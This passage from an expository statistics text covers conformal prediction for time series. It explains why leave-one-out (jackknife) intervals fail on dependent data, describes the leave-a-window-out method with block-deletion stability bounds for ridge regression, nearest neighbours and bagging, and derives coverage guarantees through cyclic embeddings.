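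However, the pairs now overlap. Suppose we predict each day's temperature from the previous two. Wednesday's temperature is the response in its own pair and an input in the pairs for Thursday and Friday. In general, a raw observation appears in L + 1 pairs, and deleting the pair in which it is the response leaves the other L pairs in the training set. The overlap also makes neighbouring pairs dependent even when the raw observations are independent.

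### A moving average in many dimensions

The jackknife can fail even without memory and with very short-range dependence. Jiang and colleagues simulated the series

Xᵢ = ωᵢ₋₁ + ωᵢ,  Yᵢ = Xᵢ₊₁,

where the ωᵢ are independent standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. The task is to predict the next vector from the current one. Two inputs are dependent only if they are neighbours in time, because they then share a noise vector.

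The experiment used 200 training pairs, two-nearest-neighbour regression and a coverage target of 90 per cent. Since the response is a vector, the prediction set is a ball around the prediction, and its radius is a quantile of the leave-one-out distances. Over 1,000 trials, the jackknife's coverage was reasonable in low dimensions but fell far below 90 per cent as the dimension d grew. Split conformal prediction stayed close to the target throughout.

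A short calculation shows why the dimension matters. The squared distance between two inputs is about 2d if they are neighbours in time and about 4d otherwise. When d is large, these distances vary little in relative terms, so the two nearest neighbours of an interior point i are almost always i − 1 and i + 1. The leave-one-out prediction is then the average of Yᵢ₋₁ and Yᵢ₊₁, and its error is

½(ωᵢ + ωᵢ₊₁ − ωᵢ₋₁ − ωᵢ₊₂).

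This has variance 1 in each coordinate, so its length is about √d.

The new point has only one neighbour in time, the pair n. The other nearest neighbour is some unrelated pair j, and the error is

ωₙ₊₂ + ½(ωₙ₊₁ − ωₙ − Yⱼ).

Its variance is 2 in each coordinate, so its length is about √(2d), which is 41 per cent greater. This is mainly because the training data contain no information about the latest noise vector, ωₙ₊₂, whereas at an interior point the corresponding vector, ωᵢ₊₁, is part of the next pair's response.

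For d = 500, 90 per cent of the leave-one-out residuals are below about 23.3, but the error at the new point is about 31.6, give or take 1, so the jackknife ball almost never contains the response. In one dimension the effect nearly disappears, because 200 inputs lie close together on a line and the two nearest are usually unrelated in time.

Leave-one-out intervals fail on time series because the ranking argument behind the jackknife theorem needs exchangeable data. Instability is not the cause, since two-nearest-neighbours has out-of-sample stability (0.01, 0) with 200 points. On exchangeable data, the theorem would therefore guarantee about 70 per cent coverage in any dimension.

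### Guessing the length of an epoch

Jiang and colleagues constructed a second example, with one-dimensional responses, to show how badly the jackknife can perform. Time is divided into epochs. After each step, the current epoch ends with probability 0.05, so epochs last 20 steps on average. The input is a random number that stays the same throughout an epoch. The response is the length K of the whole epoch plus standard Gaussian noise.

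The algorithm counts how many training points share the input's value, then predicts the response from this count with an ordinary regression method. For an interior point, the count predicts the response well because the training data usually contain the rest of its epoch, both before and after the point. At the end of the series, the current epoch is unfinished, so the count includes only the part that has already happened.

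A simplified predictor that returns the count itself shows the size of the effect. In a complete epoch of length 30, the leave-one-out count is 29 and the response is 30 plus noise, so 90 per cent of the residuals are below about 2.3. At the new point, the response exceeds the count by 1 plus the number of steps left in the epoch, plus noise. That number averages 19, so the jackknife interval covers the response only about 9 per cent of the time.

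Jiang and colleagues also fitted five regression methods to 1,000 training points instead of using the raw count. For most of the methods, the intervals were much too narrow and coverage was far below 90 per cent. The example is contrived, since a predictor with memory could infer the epoch's length from recent responses. But the dependence fades exponentially, and deleting a random training point rarely affects the last epoch, so neither slow mixing nor instability explains the failure.

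### Leaving out a window

The leave-a-window-out (LWO) method makes the stand-ins resemble the new point by hiding their immediate future:

1. For each k from 1 to n, delete pair k and the τ pairs after it, train on the rest, and compute the residual sₖ at pair k. Near the end of the series there are fewer than τ later pairs to delete.
2. Finish as in the jackknife, using the ⌈(1 − α)n⌉-th smallest of these residuals as the half-width around the full-data prediction.

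With τ = 0, this method is the jackknife. The number of training runs is the same for any τ, and the final predictor is always trained on all the data. With n = 200 and τ = 5, most of the residuals come from predictors trained on 194 pairs, compared with 199 for the jackknife and 100 for an even split.

The method keeps the pairs just before k because the training set also includes the pairs just before the new point. If we also deleted those before k, the stand-ins would be harder to predict than the new point and the intervals would be too wide. The pairs beyond the window can stay because, if τ is large enough, they carry almost no information about pair k. The method keeps them only so that the training set stays close to its full size.

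The moving average shows the difference. The table gives the typical error length for two-nearest-neighbours when d is large, calculated as before.

| Method | Residuals that set the radius | Error at the new point |
|---|---|---|
| Jackknife | √d | √(2d) |
| LWO | √(2d) | √(2d) |
| Deleting neighbours on both sides | √(3d) | √(2d) |
| Split conformal | √(3d) | √(3d) |

LWO leaves each interior point with one neighbour in time, as the new point has. Split conformal prediction also has matching columns, but its training half contains no time neighbours of the points in the other half or of the new point, so its predictions are worse and its radius is about 22 per cent larger than LWO's. Jiang and colleagues simulated this series with τ = 5 and also found that LWO's coverage was close to that of split conformal prediction, with smaller balls in every dimension.

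### How long the window must be

Jiang and colleagues recommend a window at least as long as the dependence lasts. In the moving average, pairs three or more steps apart share no noise, so τ = 2 is enough. For real data they suggest using knowledge of the subject, looking at how quickly the autocorrelations fade, or trying a few values on validation data. They have no method that chooses τ from the data and preserves a coverage guarantee.

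A window that is too short restores only part of the lost coverage. In the epoch example with the simplified predictor, τ = 20 raises the half-width from 2.3 to about 22 and the coverage from 9 to 66 per cent. Many epochs continue for more than 20 steps after the point in question, and in those cases the training data still contain some information about the future. With τ = 50, the half-width is about 45 and the coverage is about 90 per cent. Split conformal prediction would need a half-width of about 76, because the training half contains no information about the current epoch and the count is almost always zero.

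A longer window leaves less training data for the predictors that produce the residuals. If these predictors become noticeably worse than the full-data predictor, the intervals will be too wide. More generally, LWO works only if deleting a run of neighbouring points rarely changes the score at the new point by much. This condition is the block-deletion form of out-of-sample stability.

Memory can make a longer window necessary. With L lags, the response of pair k reappears as an input in the next L pairs, so removing it completely from the training data requires τ ≥ L. A shorter window may work if the oldest lags have little effect.

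### Earlier ways of deleting neighbours

Statisticians have long deleted neighbouring points when they estimate prediction error or choose between models for dependent data. In h-block cross-validation, which Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed in 1994, each point is predicted from training data that exclude the h points on either side. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) explains the reason for this gap, which is that cross-validation treats the held-out part of the sample as new data, meaning data independent of the rest.

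The two methods therefore correspond to the two meanings of risk for dependent data. The h-block method deletes observations on both sides of the held-out point to imitate a test point independent of the sample, while LWO imitates the next point in the series. The h-block method also adds a correction term, which matters in simulations when h is a sizeable fraction of n.

Later work on h-block cross-validation mostly concerned model selection. Jeff Racine showed in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data* (2000) that the method does not reliably pick the smallest correct model as n grows. He proposed hv-block cross-validation, which holds out a run of 2v + 1 points and deletes h more on each side. His argument that hv-block cross-validation is consistent assumed that every pair of points is held out together equally often. Zheng (2019), in *hv-Block Cross Validation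 is not a BIBD*, pointed out that this assumption is false, because neighbours are held out together more often than distant points. Racine's experiments favoured hv-block cross-validation, but its consistency remained unproved.

Leave-future-out cross-validation instead trains only on the points before the one it predicts. Each predicted point then has data on only one side, exactly as the new point does, but the early predictions come from very small training sets. LWO avoids that by keeping the data beyond the window. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, advise that simpler schemes such as leave-one-out and leave-future-out are adequate for a first comparison of models when serial dependence is not very strong. When it is strong, they recommend holding out several observations and scoring them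 jointly. They also found that setting some cross-validation design parameters too low or too high leads to choosing the wrong model more often.

Burman and Nolan (1992), in *Data-Dependent Estimation of Prediction Functions*, argue that ordinary cross-validation works for model selection, without deleting neighbours, when the observations have a martingale-like structure, as in one-step prediction of a stationary Markov process. Roughly, this means that the past does not help to predict the best predictor's errors. The moving average lacks this property when the predictor sees only the current input. The best prediction of Yᵢ from Xᵢ is then Xᵢ/2, and its errors at neighbouring times have a correlation of 1/6. Their result also concerns the choice between models in large samples, not the coverage of intervals based on residual quantiles.

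The block jackknife deletes runs of points to estimate the standard error of a statistic such as the mean, and it never predicts the deleted points. Kunsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, omits each run of l consecutive points in turn, recomputes the statistic, and bases the estimate on the variation among the results.

Deleting single points gives the wrong variance here too. For the mean, the ordinary jackknife estimate is the sample variance divided by n, whatever the order of the data. In the weather model of the previous section, the true variance is about nine times as large. Deleting runs of 50 days gives an estimate about 8.2 times the ordinary one, because runs of that length capture most of the covariance between nearby days. Kunsch's theory requires the run length l to grow with n while l/n goes to zero.

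*Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2018) rearranges blocks instead of deleting them. The method adds a candidate value for the next response to the series, shifts the series cyclically by whole blocks, and checks whether the candidate's score is unusually large compared with the scores after shifting. For mixing series, its coverage guarantee requires the fitted scores to be close to those of an ideal predictor, whereas LWO allows an inaccurate predictor as long as it is stable. Jiang and colleagues note that leaving out a window appears to be new in predictive inference, although similar ideas are classical in variance estimation.

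### Five predictors on simulated data

Jiang and colleagues compared LWO with the jackknife and with split conformal prediction, using an even split, for five predictors: ridge regression, ten-nearest-neighbours, a small neural network with one hidden layer, a decision tree of depth at most 5, and Gaussian kernel regression. On the moving average with d = 50, n = 200 and τ = 5, LWO had coverage close to 90 per cent for all five over 500 trials. So did split conformal prediction, but with considerably larger balls. The jackknife's coverage was too low for several predictors, most clearly ridge regression, nearest neighbours and kernel regression.

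These three predict with weighted sums of training responses, and the weights depend on how similar the inputs are. Points close together in time have similar inputs, so their responses can strongly influence the prediction. For ten-nearest-neighbours, the error variance per coordinate is about 1.8 at an interior point and 2.0 at the new one. This small difference reduces coverage to roughly three quarters because the length of a 50-dimensional error vector varies so little.

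Kernel regression used a bandwidth of 0.5, which is tiny compared with the distances between inputs in 50 dimensions. If two training inputs are at squared distances of 100 and 110 from the point being predicted, the usual Gaussian formula gives the second a weight e²⁰ times smaller, so the method is practically one-nearest-neighbour. An interior point can have a close neighbour just before or just after it in time, but the new point can only have one before it.

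Split conformal prediction gives larger balls because it trains on 100 points instead of 200. For ordinary least squares with 50 coefficients and independent data, this halving would increase the typical error by about 23 per cent.

A longer moving average, in which each input is the sum of 11 noise vectors, gave similar results. Jiang and colleagues also tried K-fold versions of the jackknife on this series. With 5 folds, the balls were large and could be conservative. With 100 folds of two points each, coverage dropped much as it did for the jackknife. A split version of the block-shifting method had reliable coverage but tended to be conservative, whereas LWO's coverage stayed near the target with smaller balls in most cases.

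### Traffic and solar power

The real data came from two public collections. Traffic contains hourly road occupancy rates from sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2015–2016, and Solar Energy contains the output of 137 plants in Alabama in 2006, measured every ten minutes. Jiang and colleagues cut one series from each into separate stretches, with 100 training pairs per stretch for Traffic and 300 for Solar Energy. Each predictor used the last 24 values to forecast the next one, and τ was 20.

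The jackknife failed most clearly on Solar Energy with nearest neighbours, where its coverage was well below the 90 per cent target. LWO brought coverage close to the target in that case. On Traffic the jackknife was generally competitive, though it fell somewhat short for some predictors, such as the decision tree. LWO was more consistent across predictors, and its coverage was usually near 90 per cent. Split conformal prediction often had good coverage too, but its intervals tended to be wider.

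The jackknife may have done better on Traffic because 24 hourly values cover a full day, whereas 24 values cover only four hours on Solar Energy. If a full day of values captures most of the past information useful for predicting the next hour, the remaining errors are nearly unpredictable, and the neighbours of a deleted point provide little information about it.

Small differences in coverage on these data may be due to chance. Two years of hourly data yield at most about 118 stretches of 100 hours separated by 48-hour gaps, and each stretch provides one forecast per predictor. The standard error of a coverage near 90 per cent is then almost 3 percentage points, so the large shortfall on Solar Energy is much stronger evidence than the mild one on Traffic.

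The window of 20 was also slightly shorter than the memory of 24, so after each deletion four training pairs still contained the deleted response among their oldest inputs. LWO nevertheless had roughly the right coverage, which suggests that this overlap did little harm.

Several other methods had good coverage on the real data, though their intervals differed in width. A localised form of split conformal prediction often gave narrower intervals than the standard form. Conformalised quantile regression, which adjusts estimated quantiles of the response, had stable coverage but sometimes wide intervals. A method that weights recent residuals to estimate the quantiles of the next residual could produce short intervals, but this sometimes reduced coverage.

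## Stability when a contiguous block is deleted

The leave-a-window-out method works only if deleting a run of consecutive points rarely changes the score at the new point by much. Block-deletion stability makes this requirement precise.

### The definition

Fix a block length ℓ. Pick a position e uniformly from 1 to n, independently of the data, and delete the ℓ points that end at e. If e is smaller than ℓ, delete points 1 to e. Call the block B and the remaining sample S∖B. The algorithm is (ν, t)-stable for blocks of length ℓ if

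P(|s(A(S), Zₙ₊₁) − s(A(S∖B), Zₙ₊₁)| ≤ t) ≥ 1 − ν.

Jiang and colleagues state the same rule by writing the block as K + 1, …, K + ℓ, with K uniform on 1 − ℓ, …, n − ℓ. For ℓ = 1, the rule reduces to deleting one random point, except that the test point is now the next one in the series.

A window of τ removes the stand-in and the τ points after it, so the matching block length is ℓ = τ + 1. For τ = 5, the algorithm must be stable to losing six consecutive points.

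The short blocks in the definition lie at the start of the series, whereas leave-a-window-out has its short windows at the end. In both cases, every length from 1 to ℓ − 1 occurs once and the full length occurs n − ℓ + 1 times. The positions are reversed because the coverage proof rotates the series so that each stand-in takes the place of the new point. With the short blocks at the start, the definition rarely removes the latest data. Most points fall in the block with probability ℓ/n, but the last point does so only when e = n, which has probability 1/n.

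### Ridge regression, one point at a time

Suppose the penalty λ applies to the average loss and stays fixed. Deleting one point from a sample of size m changes the objective by 1/m times the difference between the average loss at the other points and the loss at the deleted point. The strong convexity argument used for replacement then shows that the deletion changes any score by at most C/m, where C = σκ²/λ and σ is the steepest slope of the squared loss over the possible predictions.

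Now delete the block point by point. The sample shrinks from n to n − 1 and so on, and the changes add up to at most

t = C Σᵣ 1/(n − r) ≤ C ln(n/(n − ℓ)), with r running from 0 to ℓ − 1.

The logarithm is the integral of 1/x from n − ℓ to n, and each term of the sum is at most the integral over the matching unit interval. Since the bound covers every block, ν = 0. Jiang and colleagues give this bound for ridge regression, kernel ridge regression and the elastic net, which adds an absolute-value penalty to the squared penalty.

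With κ = λ = 1 and labels in [0, 1], C is 3. For n = 10,000 and ℓ = 20, t is 0.006, and for n = 200 and ℓ = 6, it is 0.091. Removing the whole block in one step gives Cℓ/n, which is smaller, but the difference matters only for very long blocks. At ℓ = n/2, Cℓ/n is 0.5C and t is 0.69C.

The argument makes no assumption about dependence, because uniform stability holds for every sample, including one with a block missing. Mohri and Rostamizadeh relied on the same fact when they discarded neighbouring points, adding γ to their bound for each one. The argument does need bounded data. Jiang and colleagues cite the bound for the ridge regression in their simulations, but the Gaussian vectors there are unbounded, so strictly the bound holds only outside the rare event that some value is extreme.

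For ridge regression on independent data, Liang and Barber prove a limit on the average change that grows much more slowly. It is of order √ℓ/n, because the influences of independent points partly cancel. With n = 10,000 and all constants equal to 1, the limit for deleting 100 points is only about 11 times the limit for deleting one.

The effects of deleting neighbouring points in a time series cancel less than those of deleting independent points. With the mean predictor, deleting ten independent days typically moves the mean by about 1.6/n, while deleting ten consecutive days of the earlier weather model moves it by about 3.7/n. This is not far from the 5/n for ten days that are all wet or all dry.

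### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbours algorithm is (kℓ/n, 0)-stable. For a fixed sample and new input, the k nearest training points are also fixed. Each of them falls in the random block with probability at most ℓ/n, so the block contains at least one of them with probability at most kℓ/n. If the block contains none of them, the same k points remain the nearest after the deletion and the prediction does not change.

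As with a single deletion, the bound holds for each data set separately, however its points depend on each other, as long as the position of the block does not depend on the data.

The bound adds up the k probabilities as if no block could contain two neighbours. This is accurate if the neighbours are at least ℓ steps apart. If they are k consecutive points in the middle of the series, a block contains any of them only when it ends at one of them or within ℓ − 1 steps after the last, so the probability falls to (k + ℓ − 1)/n. If they are the latest k points, the probability falls to k/n, because no block can end after the series does.

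In Jiang and colleagues' traffic data, with k = 10, n = 100 and a window of 20, the general formula gives 10 × 21/100 = 2.1, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The bound is 0.30 if the ten neighbours are consecutive and 0.10 if they are the latest ten. In their simulated moving average, with n = 200 and ℓ = 6, the general formula gives 0.30. Ten neighbours scattered at random would give about 0.26, so a finer count helps little when the neighbours are unrelated in time.

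### A regime that occurs once

Deleting a block of ℓ points can change an algorithm's output by far more than ℓ times the largest change from deleting a single point from the full sample. Suppose that a feature has the value 1 in 20 consecutive points, all with label 1, and the value 0 everywhere else. Ridge regression on this feature alone, with a penalty of 1 on the summed loss, gives a coefficient of 20/21. Deleting j of the 20 points changes the coefficient to (20 − j)/(21 − j).

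| Points deleted from the run | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.952 |
| 1 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.909 |
| 15 | 0.833 |
| 19 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0 |

Deleting any single point moves the prediction by at most 0.0024, even at a test point that has the feature. Deleting all twenty points in the run moves it by 0.952, far more than twenty times the single-point bound, which is 0.048. The points are redundant, so deleting one has little effect while the others remain, but deleting the last one moves the coefficient by 0.5. Single-deletion stability at the full sample therefore does not imply block stability. The point-by-point argument also needs stability at every intermediate sample, which uniform stability with a fixed λ provides.

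Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this effect amplification. They show that if a data set contains c identical copies of a point with leverage h, deleting all of them changes a least-squares prediction

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times as much as deleting one. The formula also holds for ridge regression with a fixed total penalty. Here h = 1/21 and c = 20, so the ratio is 400. It has no upper limit, because ch can be arbitrarily close to 1. With a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1, it would be 3,820.

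With independent data, we can bound the average effect of deleting ℓ points by adding up the average effects of single deletions at sample sizes n, n − 1, …, n − ℓ + 1. This works because the remaining points are still an independent sample, only slightly smaller. However, deleting a contiguous block from a time series can remove every observation from a regime, so the same argument may fail.

The penalty on the average loss avoids the problem, but the predictor then hardly learns the regime. With λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the total penalty is 1,000 and the coefficient is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. No block can then move the prediction by more than 0.02, but the error in the regime is 0.98.

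### Averaging over positions

An algorithm can be stable under block deletion despite a rare regime, because a randomly placed block seldom overlaps it. With n = 10,000, ℓ = 20 and the run somewhere in the middle of the series, only 39 of the 10,000 block positions overlap the run. The coefficient moves by more than 0.05 only if the block removes at least 11 of the run's 20 points, which happens at 19 positions. The algorithm is therefore stable with ν = 0.0019 and t = 0.05, even at a test point that has the feature. If only one test point in 500 has the feature, ν drops to about 0.000004, because predictions at the other test points never change.

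A forecaster who is in the rare regime now can take little reassurance from this average. The prediction in that regime depends on a single past episode, whose 20 points may contain little more information than one point. Even if an algorithm's predictions in this regime changed completely whichever block we deleted, ν would still be at most 1/500.

The problem does show up in the leave-a-window-out residuals, but in too few of them. With τ = 19, the predictor for the j-th point of the run uses only the j − 1 points before it, and its residual is 1/j. The residuals fall from 1 at the start of the run to 0.05 at the end. But 20 residuals out of 10,000 hardly affect a 90 per cent quantile, so ordinary periods determine the width of the interval in the rare regime too.

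### The exact formula for ridge regression

An analyst who uses ridge regression can calculate the effect of every block without retraining. Let e_B be the vector of residuals in the block, X_B the matrix of its inputs, and G = XᵀX + nλI as before. Define

H_B = X_B G⁻¹ X_Bᵀ.

The diagonal entries of H_B are the leverages. Each off-diagonal entry is the change in the fitted value at one point in the block when the label of another increases by one unit.

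The derivation for a single point carries over if p is now the vector of predictions in the block after training without it. Putting the block back with the labels p leaves the predictor unchanged, so the fitted values ŷ_B + H_B(p − y_B) must equal p. Solving gives

y_B − p = (I − H_B)⁻¹ e_B.

*Functional principal components analysis via penalized rank one approximation* (2008) derives the block formula in this way, and *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) uses a version for whole folds. Deleting block B reduces the coefficients w by G⁻¹X_Bᵀ(I − H_B)⁻¹e_B, so the prediction at a new input falls by the inner product of this vector with that input.

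In the rare-regime example, every entry of H_B and every residual is 1/21. The single-point formula multiplies a residual by 21/20, which gives 0.05. The block formula multiplies it by 21, which gives 1, the correct error when the regime is deleted.

The five-point example from earlier shows the same effect on less extreme data. Deleting the fourth point lowers w by 0.115 and deleting the fifth lowers it by 0.026, but deleting both lowers it by 0.265, nearly twice the sum. Their residuals are 0.387 and 0.071 when each is left out alone, and 0.508 and 0.309 when both are left out. Effects can also partly cancel, which Hu and colleagues call cancellation. Deleting the first two points lowers w by 0.028, less than the 0.031 for the second point alone, because the first point has the opposite effect on w. Hu and colleagues show that picking the points with the largest individual effects can miss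 the most influential group because of such interactions.

For leave-a-window-out, the residual at the stand-in is the first entry of (I − H_B)⁻¹e_B. With n = 200 and τ = 5, this means fitting the full model once and solving 200 linear systems of at most six equations, instead of refitting the model 200 times.

Like the single-point formula, this one assumes that the total penalty stays fixed at nλ. If λ is instead set relative to the average loss, retraining on n − ℓ points reduces the total penalty to (n − ℓ)λ. The correction is to compute both the full-data residuals and G with this smaller penalty. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives this correction for one point, and it extends directly to blocks.

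### Bagging

Jiang and colleagues extend the guarantees for bagging from single points to blocks by using the triangle inequality to add up the effects of successive single deletions. The worst-case guarantee extends immediately. Suppose that the base predictions lie in [0, 1], that each bag includes each point independently with probability p, and that we average over very many bags. Soloff and colleagues show that deleting one point then moves the prediction by at most p, so deleting a block of ℓ points moves it by at most pℓ. For ℓ = 20, this limit is 0.2 when p = 0.01, but it is 10 when p = 0.5, which is useless because the prediction can never move by more than 1.

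The much stronger average-case theorem allows a few influential points, which makes it harder to bound the effect of deleting a block by summing the bounds for single deletions. After deleting point i, we must delete point i + 1, and for every i this next point could be one of the influential points in the reduced data set.

We can instead repeat the proof of that theorem with whole blocks in place of points. A bag omits a given block with probability q = (1 − p)^ℓ, and it omits non-overlapping blocks independently. The same covariance argument shows that at most (1 − q)/(4qt²) non-overlapping blocks can each move the prediction by more than t. The n possible positions split into ℓ groups of non-overlapping blocks, so bagging is (ν, t)-stable whenever

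ν t² ≥ ℓ(1 − q)/(4nq).

The table gives the resulting t for n = 10,000 and ν = 0.05.

| Block length | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.27 | above 1 |

Half-size bags give good stability when a single point is deleted but poor stability when a block is deleted, because almost every bag contains part of the block. Consider a base algorithm that returns 1 if its bag contains any point of a particular 20-point run and 0 otherwise. With half-size bags (p = 0.5), deleting one point of the run changes the bagged prediction by about a millionth, whereas deleting the whole run changes it from almost 1 to 0. Time series with long-lasting dependence therefore need much smaller bags, which usually reduce accuracy.

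As with single deletions, the result assumes only that predictions are bounded. It would therefore also apply to a bagged version of the small neural network in Jiang and colleagues' simulations, although they describe the network itself as not verifiably stable.

### Learners that favour recent data

Forecasters often give recent observations more weight. For example, a predictor might average past responses between 0 and 1, with weights that fall by 10 per cent for each step back in time. The last 20 points then carry 88 per cent of the weight, so deleting them can change the prediction by as much as 0.88.

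This predictor is still very stable on a long series under the definition. Deleting a block moves the prediction by at most the block's share of the weight. For ℓ = 20, this share exceeds 0.05 only if the block ends among the last 28 points, so at t = 0.05, ν is 0.0028 when n = 10,000 and 0.14 when n = 200. The prediction depends on roughly the same few dozen points in both cases, and the longer series only makes the random block less likely to overlap them.

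A more serious obstacle is that Jiang and colleagues' coverage theorems require an algorithm that ignores the order of its training pairs, and weighting by position violates this requirement. The residuals also no longer measure the kind of error the final predictor makes. In a series of 10,000 points, the predictor for the stand-in at position 5,000 still puts most of its weight on the points near 10,000. Its residual reflects a gap of about 5,000 steps, whereas the final predictor forecasts one step ahead. If the series drifts slowly, most residuals are far too large, which makes the intervals far too wide.

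Bagging can restore the symmetry, but Soloff and colleagues' version puts the points in each bag in random order, which removes the information about which ones are recent. Liang and Barber cite 2023 work by Amann and colleagues that proves coverage for the jackknife on independent data without requiring symmetry. For a time series, a predictor with memory is a simpler solution, because it preserves the symmetry and bases each stand-in's prediction on the stand-in's own recent past.

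## Coverage guarantees for dependent data

The jackknife's coverage proof swaps a training point with the new point, which changes the joint distribution of a time series. The proof for the leave-a-window-out (LWO) method instead rotates the series, moving points from the beginning to the end in order. Neighbouring points stay adjacent except where the old end meets the old beginning, and adding a few hypothetical points can repair that join.

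### A series on a circle

A sequence is *cyclically exchangeable* if moving any number of points from its beginning to its end leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Every exchangeable sequence has this property, and some sequences with strong dependence between neighbours do too.

The moving average from the earlier simulation is an example. We place 203 independent noise vectors on a circle and let each X be the sum of two neighbouring ones. This gives 203 data pairs (Xᵢ, Xᵢ₊₁), each of which depends on three consecutive noise vectors. Rotation relabels the noise, so the sequence of pairs is cyclically exchangeable. Any 201 consecutive pairs involve 203 distinct noise vectors, just as in the ordinary series, so the 200 training pairs and one new pair have the same joint distribution as 201 consecutive pairs on the circle. A longer circle would also work, but the two extra pairs are necessary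 because on a circle of 201 the first and last pairs would share noise.

Chernozhukov and colleagues already used rotations in 2018. Their method has exact coverage without any stability assumption if the series itself is cyclically exchangeable. Real series seldom are, because the end does not connect to the beginning. Jiang and colleagues add the imaginary points to connect the two.

The *cyclic embedding coefficient* ρ_τ measures how far a series is from fitting on a circle. It is the smallest total variation distance between the distribution of the series and that of the first n + 1 points of any cyclically exchangeable sequence of n + τ + 1 points. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the moving average, ρ_τ = 0 for every τ ≥ 2.

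### Rotating the scores

Suppose that the n training points and the new point embed exactly in a cyclically exchangeable sequence of n + τ + 1 points. Suppose also that the algorithm ignores the order of its training pairs and is (ν, t)-stable for blocks of length τ + 1. Jiang and colleagues prove that the LWO interval, widened by t on each side, has coverage of at least

1 − α − 2√ν − (τ + 1)/n.

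The proof gives every point on the circle a score. The score of point k is the error at k of a predictor trained on the n points that remain after removing k and the τ points after it. For the new point, n + 1, those τ points are the imaginary ones, so its predictor is trained on the n real training points, and its score is the error that the interval has to cover.

Rotating the circle moves each score along with its point and leaves the set of scores unchanged. The new point is therefore no more likely than any other to have one of the largest scores, and its score is at most the (1 − α′)-quantile of them all with probability at least 1 − α′, for any α′. (Jiang and colleagues call the scores exchangeable. Rotation makes them only cyclically exchangeable, but that is enough here.)

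Only n of the n + τ + 1 scores belong to training points. Leaving out the others can shift the quantile by at most (τ + 1)/n, which explains the last term of the bound.

We cannot compute the circular score of a training point, because its predictor also trains on the new point and the imaginary ones. The LWO residual at k comes from the same training set without those τ + 1 consecutive points, some of which the window has already removed when k is near the end. If we rotate the circle so that k takes the place of the new point, we are comparing a predictor trained on all n points with one trained without a block of at most τ + 1 of them. As k runs from 1 to n, the block takes each position in the definition of block-deletion stability exactly once. The probability that the two scores differ by more than t, averaged over k, is therefore at most ν. By the quantile lemma, this gives a loss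 of 2√ν.

### Series that almost fit

If the embedding is only approximate, the guarantee becomes

1 − α − ρ_τ − (τ + 1)/n − 2√(ν + ρ_τ).

The coefficient appears twice because the proof moves from the actual series to the circle twice, once for the stability condition and once for the coverage.

For the weather model, in which each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9, we can construct a good embedding directly. We place n + τ + 1 days on a circle and give each pattern of wet and dry days a probability proportional to a product of factors, with 0.9 for each pair of neighbouring days that match and 0.1 for each pair that differ. The product includes the pair that closes the circle, so rotating a pattern does not change its probability. Apart from a negligible correction, the probability of any pattern over n + 1 consecutive days is then its probability in the ordinary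 model multiplied by 1 + 0.8^(τ+1) if the first and last days match, or by 1 − 0.8^(τ+1) if they differ. So ρ_τ is at most about 0.8^(τ+1)/2, which is 0.13 for τ = 5 and 0.005 for τ = 20. The same bound holds if each data pair depends on the day's weather and on independent noise.

With n = 10,000 and an algorithm with ν = 0, the best window is about 65 days, and the guaranteed coverage for a 90 per cent target is 89.2 per cent.

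Jiang and colleagues also give a general bound for stationary series. It uses the β-mixing coefficient and a second coefficient β*(τ), which measures how much the past and the future still depend on each other once the τ points between them are known. In a Markov chain β*(τ) = 0. Writing β(τ + 1) for the dependence across a gap of τ missing points, they show that

ρ_τ ≤ 2β(τ + 1) + 2β*(τ) + 4τ/(n + τ + 1).

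To prove this, they draw τ imaginary points that fit both the end and the beginning of the series, and then rotate the circle by a random amount. For 4τ of the possible rotations, the join lies too close to the edge of the observed stretch for the argument to work, and the proof counts the distance as 1, its largest possible value. The resulting guarantee is

1 − α − 3√(ν + 2β(τ + 1) + 2β*(τ) + (5τ + 1)/n).

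For the same weather data with ν = 0, this is at most 53 per cent, compared with 89.2 per cent from the direct embedding. The difference comes mainly from the 4τ rotations, because their small share of the total is now under a square root, which makes it larger.

The general bound also works poorly for the moving average, even though that series embeds exactly. Two one-dimensional values with τ others between them are unconditionally independent, but conditional on those others, their correlation is 1/(τ + 2) in absolute value. β* therefore decays slowly as τ grows, so it is better to use the exact embedding.

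### Series that are only mixing

When a series mixes but is far from Markov, Jiang and colleagues avoid constructing the join by blanking out a random run of τ points. Suppose n + 1 real points and τ blanks are arranged in a circle. Cutting the circle at a random place gives the later part of the series, then the gap, then the earlier part. In the actual series with a gap, the earlier part comes first. If dependence fades within τ points, the two parts are almost independent in both cases, so for a stationary series the order hardly matters.

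The *switch coefficients*, introduced by Barber and Pananjady, measure how much the distribution of a series changes when its earlier and later parts swap places. Deleting τ consecutive points leaves a points before the gap and b after it. The switch coefficient is the total variation distance between the distribution of these remaining points and that of the last a points of the series followed by the first b. Ψ_τ denotes its average over all positions of the gap. For stationary series, Ψ_τ ≤ 2β(τ + 1). Ψ_τ can also be small without mixing. For example, if a single coin toss determines every value in the series, the points are exchangeable and Ψ_τ = 0, although the dependence never fades.

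The guarantee for stationary, β-mixing series is

1 − α − 5√(ν + (2τ + 2)/n + 2β(τ + 1)),

for an interval widened by 3t. It requires stability when two blocks are missing. One is the gap that makes the embedding possible, and the other is the block that the LWO comparison removes. The first part of the proof establishes coverage for LWO on the series with the gap, so the algorithm must be stable to a deleted block when the gap is already there. The second part restores the gap, which must not change the score at the new point much, or the residuals at the stand-ins, whose own windows are missing too.

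The extra condition adds almost no restriction for nearest neighbours and ridge regression, because their stability bounds hold for every sample, including one with a gap. But one-block stability does not imply the extra condition in general. For example, an algorithm that switches to a different model whenever it has fewer than n − τ − 1 training points is unaffected by the loss of one block of τ + 1 points but switches models when it loses a second.

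### The bounds in numbers

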